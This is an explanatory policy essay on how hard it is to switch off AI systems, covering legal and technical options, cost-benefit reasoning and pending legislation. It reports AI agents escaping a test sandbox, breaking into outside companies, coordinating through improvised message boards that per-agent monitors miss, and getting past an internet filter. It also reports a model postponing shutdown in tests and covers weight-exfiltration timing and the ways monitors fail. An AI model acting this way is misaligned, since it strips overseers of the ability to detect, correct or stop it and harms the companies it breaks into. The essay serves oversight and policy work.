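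The United States has emergency powers over the electricity that data centres use, but their purpose is to prevent blackouts. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that allows a power distributor to tell large customers to switch to their backup supplies. This frees electricity for everyone else while the computers keep running.

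Stopping the computers also requires cutting the backup supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could check whether this had happened by measuring the site's power use or the heat it gives off. An operator could also unplug only the AI chips, which would leave other customers' computers in the same building running. But cutting the backup supply and unplugging the chips both require access to the site, and an operator who grants access could shut down the machines anyway. Cutting the grid supply therefore works least well when the operator won't cooperate, although authorities would need it most in that situation.

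### Smaller sites and copied weights

The largest data centres are hard to hide, but a dangerous system may not need one to run. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would be a 500-gigabyte file, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A single server with eight AI chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold and run it. Training such a model would take thousands of chips weeks or months. Monitoring the largest data centers could therefore help governments find out who is training powerful models, but it would be much less useful for finding every copy.

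Copying can also be faster than any official response. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the file takes less than seven minutes to send. Developers can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying would take more than four and a half days, which would give people a fair chance of noticing it.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1, and they cannot recall the copies others have saved. If somebody later discovered a dangerous ability in such a model, no one would have a list of the computers running it.

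An agent can also move without copying the model's weights. The ordinary software that carries out a model's commands is usually much smaller than the model and can run on a different computer. If an agent copies only this software, it still has to send requests to the original model, and the developer can stop it by refusing them. This no longer works if the software can switch to another company's model or to published weights.

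Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and order a shutdown.

### Where the copies are

How well an off-switch works depends mostly on where the system runs and who controls the computers. If every copy is on the developer's own machines, the developer can end the instances, block the credentials and disconnect the servers without asking anyone else. This is when "just switch it off" is a good answer, provided somebody knows there is a reason to do it.

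A system is harder to stop when it runs on machines that can be identified but belong to someone else. The developer may have no access to it, the firm using it may not believe the warning, and the owner of the building may want a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports that getting such an order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. The switch still works, but its slowness makes it useful mainly against a system that cannot move to other machines.

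If a system has copies in unknown places, people may be unable to switch it off, because the remaining copies can replace any that are shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that software for recognising AI-written text might help locate a rogue system. This would help little if the system produced little text or wrote much like the many legitimate AI systems.

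The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested models separately on tasks that self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. Their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though the institute judged at the time that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

Completing every step of self-replication is much harder than completing any one step. If there were five steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But if the model improved to 90% on each step, it would succeed 59% of the time. It might also get many attempts, although each failure would give people another chance to notice.

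Incidents in 2026 have shown that some of the steps are possible outside a laboratory. According to the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into another company's systems. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April, after a contractor mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

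A model that can break into other people's computers has one of the abilities it would need to survive a shutdown. It would also have to obtain its weights, move them to suitable machines and keep those machines running without the owners noticing the load or the bill. Uncontrolled copies of a leading model still look unlikely if its developer guards the weights, but less unlikely than when the institute made its judgement. In September, Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

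Published models are different because people have already spread copies of them, so an agent that used one wouldn't have to steal any weights. These models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the harm they could do, but they remain available after their developers withdraw them.

### A switch that nobody knew to use

In July 2026, OpenAI had control of the agents it needed to stop but did not know it needed to stop them. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents escaped from the closed environment OpenAI had set up for the test and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers.

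The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A perfect off-switch would have made no difference before then, because nobody at OpenAI had a reason to use it.

The Indian Express (2026) reports that the agents shared information through message boards they improvised. This makes detection harder, because a monitor that examines each agent separately may find many harmless-looking steps and miss the plan that connects them.

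Before the attack, nobody at OpenAI had to act until they were sure there was a danger. The company has since changed its procedures. According to Axios, an automated monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in. But the company overhauled the system after learning what these agents had done, so flagging the same incident in hindsight is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. The monitoring also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always show why a model acts.

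Thirty minutes is a short time for people to investigate an alarm, but long enough to send a 500-gigabyte file four times over a fast connection. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the delay but also stop harmless work whenever the monitor made a mistake.

### Options for a system that has spread

In a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer also examined three ways governments could respond to a rogue system with copies all over the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one.

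The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth. It can damage electronics over a very wide area, including the computers that run hospitals, water supplies and telephones as well as those running the rogue system. Computers outside that area would survive, so governments might have to repeat the explosion over much of the world. This could easily do more harm than most of the dangers people might want to prevent with it.

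Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it would interrupt payments, deliveries, medical services and the communications that governments need in an emergency. No single switch could do it, because thousands of companies and governments run its networks. The computers would also stay on, so copies of the system could keep running locally and resume contact when the internet came back, unless people had found them first.

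Hunting the system with other AI programs would cause the least damage if it worked. The programs could search for copies, disrupt them and keep up with their speed. But they might need to spread and break into computers to reach those copies, the same abilities that made the original system dangerous. Defenders would have to be sure they could switch these programs off. Hall describes the idea as far more speculative than ordinary isolation and containment, and Vermeer told him that responding on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

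*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* adds two other last resorts: shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using cyber weapons on a large scale. It says shutdown is relatively straightforward while a system remains inside data centres but may not be technically feasible once it has spread. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, people have to restrict beforehand what an AI system could attack.

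Engineers could also design chips that stop by default. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating licence" for chips in 2024, according to Axios. Authorities could then stop every copy by withholding permission, without having to find each one.

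This would work only on chips with the mechanism built in. A system could keep running on older chips, and countries that make or use the new ones would have to agree on the rules. The Indian Express notes that redesigning chips could take years and that hackers could try to seize a kill switch. A signal that can stop every AI chip within a minute would be a very attractive target, so the switch would need strong protection.

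### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked a visitor whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. The visitor's answer grew into the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that make any system hard to stop: speed, invisibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. None of these requires the system to want to survive, and enough of any one can make it very hard to unplug.

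Speed and invisibility both reduce the time people have to act. A system may gain power too quickly for anyone to respond, or slowly without anyone noticing. People may also see a system's power but fail to see that it is heading towards a harmful result. Better detection can compensate for speed by giving people more time to respond.

Software engineers work hard to make systems robust, meaning able to survive the loss of some of their parts. They treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and they even plan for somebody pulling the power supply out of a machine. A company that runs its model in several data centres so that customers never lose service also makes the model harder to unplug, even if nobody intended that. Robustness needn't prevent a deliberate shutdown if the company keeps a command that reaches every site, but somebody has to build and test that command.

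Defence covers anything a system could use against people trying to stop it, including weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection. HAL and Skynet defend themselves by force, but a system could also be protected by a contract or by users who campaign to keep it.

Expansion often leads to the other properties. A program that doubles its copies each day has eight copies after three days and more than a thousand after ten. People are likely to overlook it at first and then find it growing faster than they can remove it. According to the essay, licensing and monitoring computers would probably come too late once such a program was loose.

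People who depend on an AI system are reluctant to switch it off, even when the switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping an AI process could itself be hazardous if the process supports essential services or if other people have already acted on its results. According to the essay on unplugging, dependence will probably cause trouble sooner than the other properties, partly because people may come to regard AI systems as friends or partners and object to switching them off.

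Armies can depend on a system too. Elon Musk's company xAI faces a lawsuit over its gas plant, which powers a data centre. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the US Department of Defense called the data centre critical to national security. The department revealed that the military had used Grok, xAI's model, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran.

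## Who decides to switch a system off, and what it costs

To switch a system off, people have to notice a problem, judge how dangerous it is, find someone with the authority to act and accept the losses that follow. In July, OpenAI's staff failed to notice for days that their own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even when people notice a danger in time, they may leave the system running because the losses would be too great or because nobody is sure who may order a shutdown. An army that relies on a model in wartime has a strong reason to keep it running, even if somebody reports that it is behaving oddly. So do a hospital that depends on a model and the company that sells it.

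### When stopping is worth the cost

Stopping a system pays on average when

p × H × s > C

where p is the probability that the system will do harm if it keeps running, H is the size of the harm, s is the chance that the switch works, and C is the cost of stopping. The left side is the harm that people can expect to avoid by using the switch.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm and that stopping it would cost $4 billion. If the switch is sure to work, using it avoids $10 billion of harm on average, so people should stop the system even though there is a 98% chance that it would have done no harm. If the switch works only 30% of the time, using it avoids $3 billion on average, which is less than the cost, assuming a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. People therefore have less reason to try an unreliable switch.

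With a switch that is certain to work, stopping the system is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 0.8%. With the unreliable switch, the chance has to exceed about 2.7%. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Two competent engineers could look at the same logs and estimate 0.5% and 5%. If they followed the formula, the first would leave the system running and the second would switch it off.

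False alarms make a sound shutdown policy look foolish. At a 2% chance of harm, 49 of every 50 shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary. Fifty shutdowns would cost $200 billion and prevent $500 billion of harm, so the policy is a good one. But the official who follows it will seem wrong nearly every time, and her employers may well replace her before the fiftieth shutdown.

Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the switch has a 90% chance of working today, and one more day of investigation would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. Stopping now avoids $9 billion of harm on average and costs $4 billion, a net gain of $5 billion. If the switch will still have an 80% chance of working tomorrow, waiting is better, with an average gain of about $7.9 billion, because people will pay for a shutdown only if the danger is real. But if the system is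 spreading and the switch will have only a 40% chance of working tomorrow, the average gain from waiting falls to about $3.9 billion, so stopping today is better. Both estimates for waiting leave out any harm the system does during the extra day.

The harm may also fall mostly on people other than the one who decides. If a company would bear only a tenth of the $500 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, stopping saves it $1 billion in expected losses and costs it $4 billion. Its managers could do the calculation correctly and keep the system running, leaving everyone else at risk of the other $450 billion in losses.

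### What makes people hesitate

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" for using a kill switch, because shutting a system down harms both operations and competitiveness. A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A pause required of every company would harm each one less, because they would all lose sales but none would fall behind the others.

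Shutting down a model also costs the customers who have built their work around it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that their workflows could be "disrupted overnight" if it became unavailable. Small firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on one model and have less money to keep an alternative ready. Barlet and others advise companies to list which processes use which models and to arrange substitutes for the important ones. Substitutes also make the off-switch more usable. If they cut the cost of a shutdown from $4 billion to $1 billion, a shutdown is worthwhile at a 0.2% chance of harm instead of 0.8%.

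Few firms seem to have prepared. ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. It sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings, but its question was concrete.

Users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people complained, and some described the old model as a friend. OpenAI responded by restoring it for paying subscribers within days. People might accept a shutdown more readily if they were told the model was about to cause a disaster, which nobody had claimed about GPT-4o. Still, a company that expects such complaints has one more reason to delay switching a model off.

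The system itself might argue against being stopped. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result matters more here because it measures what people did. An engineer deciding whether to stop a system is harder to persuade than a potential donor, since she may expect manipulation and can check the logs. But in the example with a sure switch, the system would only have to lower her estimate of the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5% for stopping to no longer seem worth $4 billion.

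Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is hopeless without policies that settle in advance how a company will respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, requires staff to pause a flagged activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes. This rule leaves the system less to argue about, and it protects employees who stop something harmless, because they were following policy.

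### The systems that people stopped in 2026

Companies do stop their systems, and the fastest case of the year began with a government order. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) reported this by 12:12 am, less than seven hours after the order arrived.

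The government gave the order because it believed somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what the model will do, not because a machine had escaped control. Anthropic complied before disputing the order. It said the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described only one narrow method, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could do the same and that defenders used the ability every day. The company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

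Anthropic's other models kept running. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists Claude Opus 4.8 among them, so customers had a fallback, though any firm whose software called Fable 5 directly could have lost service without warning. It also describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July. The model had been off the market for almost three weeks because of a disputed judgement.

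OpenAI took longer to make its own decisions to stop. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, Axios reported that the company had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI did not pause products already on sale, and on 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

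On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (inference means running a finished model). It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

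After discovering break-ins by its Claude models, Anthropic halted outside testing of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The break-ins had begun in April, so the models kept taking similar tests for months before anyone knew there was a reason to stop.

These cases show that companies can stop despite commercial pressure. But they mostly stopped training, tests and an unreleased product, which no customer depended on yet. The one model they withdrew from the public went offline because a government told its developer to restrict it. In every case the developer controlled the computers, and there is no report that a model tried to prevent the decision. The year's record is therefore good evidence that firms will accept moderate losses after a frightening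 incident, but it is little help in predicting whether a firm would withdraw its best-selling model over a 2% chance that it was dangerous.

### Bills before the US Congress

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to have an off-switch. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply only to systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

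Such a company would have to remain able to stop its system running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Even if it causes no harm, an incident also counts if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, gains access to its own weights without permission or pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

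After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had. The company would also have to preserve the weights so that a mistaken shutdown could be reversed.

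Any order would have to be proportionate. The department could begin by slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Under the rule for stopping, a partial restriction can be worth imposing even when a full shutdown is not. If there is a 0.5% chance of $500 billion of harm, a full shutdown that costs $4 billion avoids only $2.5 billion of harm on average. A partial restriction that prevents half of the harm avoids $1.25 billion on average and costs $0.5 billion.

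A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. One earning $40 billion a year from a system takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford the fine for some time if it were determined to keep the system running. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

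The bill probably would not have covered the incident that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack also involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue over whether the testing exclusion applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But an emergency power should not depend on winning that argument during an attack. DW makes a similar criticism and adds that the bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies.

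In other respects the definitions are very broad. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, models occasionally postponed a shutdown to finish some work. If postponing counts as interfering with a lawful instruction, a large developer might have incidents to report every day. Officials could sort through the reports, but they would be more likely to miss a serious warning.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January.

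The rival approach leaves the decision to the companies. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown mechanism. He tried to fast-track it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, so the Senate never voted on the merits. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican from New Jersey, introduced a bill with the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro.

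The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidelines for tracking agents, identifying who runs them and revoking their access. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had discussed a wider law that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state rules. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

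The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Before the election, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so the Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have sponsored these bills, but in early December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

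### California, the European Union and Britain

California nearly had such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous. The Indian Express reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to draft a safety guide and consider a kill switch among its options, and that he blamed the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight. The order does not require any company to build a kill switch.

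Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops them in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and those that manage critical infrastructure. A safe state matters because a program that controls a chemical plant can do damage by stopping in the middle of a process.

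The duty does not yet apply, because a law that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 14 also applies to one system in one place, so a bank employee could halt the program that scores loan applications while the model behind it kept running for every other customer. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model itself.

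Hale (2026) reported in September, in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in his title, which ends with "created in the US", contains the reasonable objection that a British law cannot switch off computers in Virginia. But Britain could require a switch for models running in its own data centres, and it could make foreign companies agree to one as a condition of selling there.

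### What American authorities could lawfully do today

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. They judge the existing powers to force a network disconnection to be ill-suited, untested or both. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

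Stopping Fable 5 took only seven hours, but the government knew whom to write to, and Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with cases where the developer is unwilling or no longer able to act, where its own monitoring has been turned against it, or where people cannot agree in time that anyone has lost control. They do not claim that the law would hold officials back in a catastrophe, since governments might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The gap matters most for a moderately dangerous system on computers that everyone can identify, because officials would still feel bound by the rules and a power cut might help.

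They also argue that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their scenario of the runaway hacking agent, for example, the firm that runs the agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the firm. The Act might well cover the developer that licensed the model, but the developer cannot reach the agent. Homeland Security could close this gap in the detailed rules, for instance by requiring developers to keep a way to disable the models they license.

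### The case for a legal duty, and the case against

The best argument for requiring an off-switch is that a company that would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a disaster will take risks that are bad for everyone else. An order backed by large enough fines can correct this. If competitors must follow the same rule, a company also loses less ground to them by stopping. The requirement has to come before an emergency, because by then it is too late to build a switch, and the Kiteworks survey suggests that many organisations will not build one unprompted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* compares the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake.

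Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC News that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of an off-switch, because systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down. The Hugging Face attack supports putting monitoring first, since OpenAI lacked the knowledge to use a switch that would have worked. But monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on what it finds. A law passed in 2027 also has to suit the systems of 2028 and later, which may be better at seizing computers.

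Rand Paul worried that a broad mandate would reach everyday software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds largely address his concern, but thresholds also leave out dangerous models that were cheap to train, as Newsom objected in 2024, and developers that publish their models' weights and earn little from them. The bill would let Homeland Security update the definitions every year.

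Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use such a power in time to stop an intrusion. He thinks they are "far more likely" to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also predicts that companies would do only what the rule required instead of competing to be safer. His doubt about timing is well founded, because the emergency power begins only after an incident occurs and three departments confer. His prediction about competition is less convincing, since the companies were free to compete on safety before July and still let their models break into other people's systems.

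Government misuse is a real danger. Officials could threaten a company whose owner they disliked, or stop a model that embarrassed them. The Fable 5 order shows how much they can do with a short letter and few reasons, under a law Congress wrote for other purposes. A dedicated statute might restrain them more, because the House bill requires a stated kind of incident and a report to Congress, and allows for court review. Even so, a company would have to obey a bad order for up to a week before the department had to reconsider it, and for longer before a judge did.

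Criminals or a hostile state could also seize the switch. The Indian Express notes that stopping a system abruptly could disrupt closely connected power grids and financial systems. The more a country depends on a model, the more damage an enemy can do by turning it off. An attacker could stop the models that defenders use to find flaws in their own systems, while keeping his own copy of a published model.

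Engineers can make an off-switch harder to misuse by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, but this also makes a justified shutdown less likely. Suppose each person would wrongly approve a needless shutdown 5% of the time and rightly approve a necessary one 90% of the time. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals cuts the chance of a needless shutdown to 0.25% and the chance of a necessary one to 81%. Two approvals make sense for a model that runs hospital equipment, where a needless shutdown could kill people, but one worried engineer should be enough to shut down an experimental agent that nobody relies on yet.
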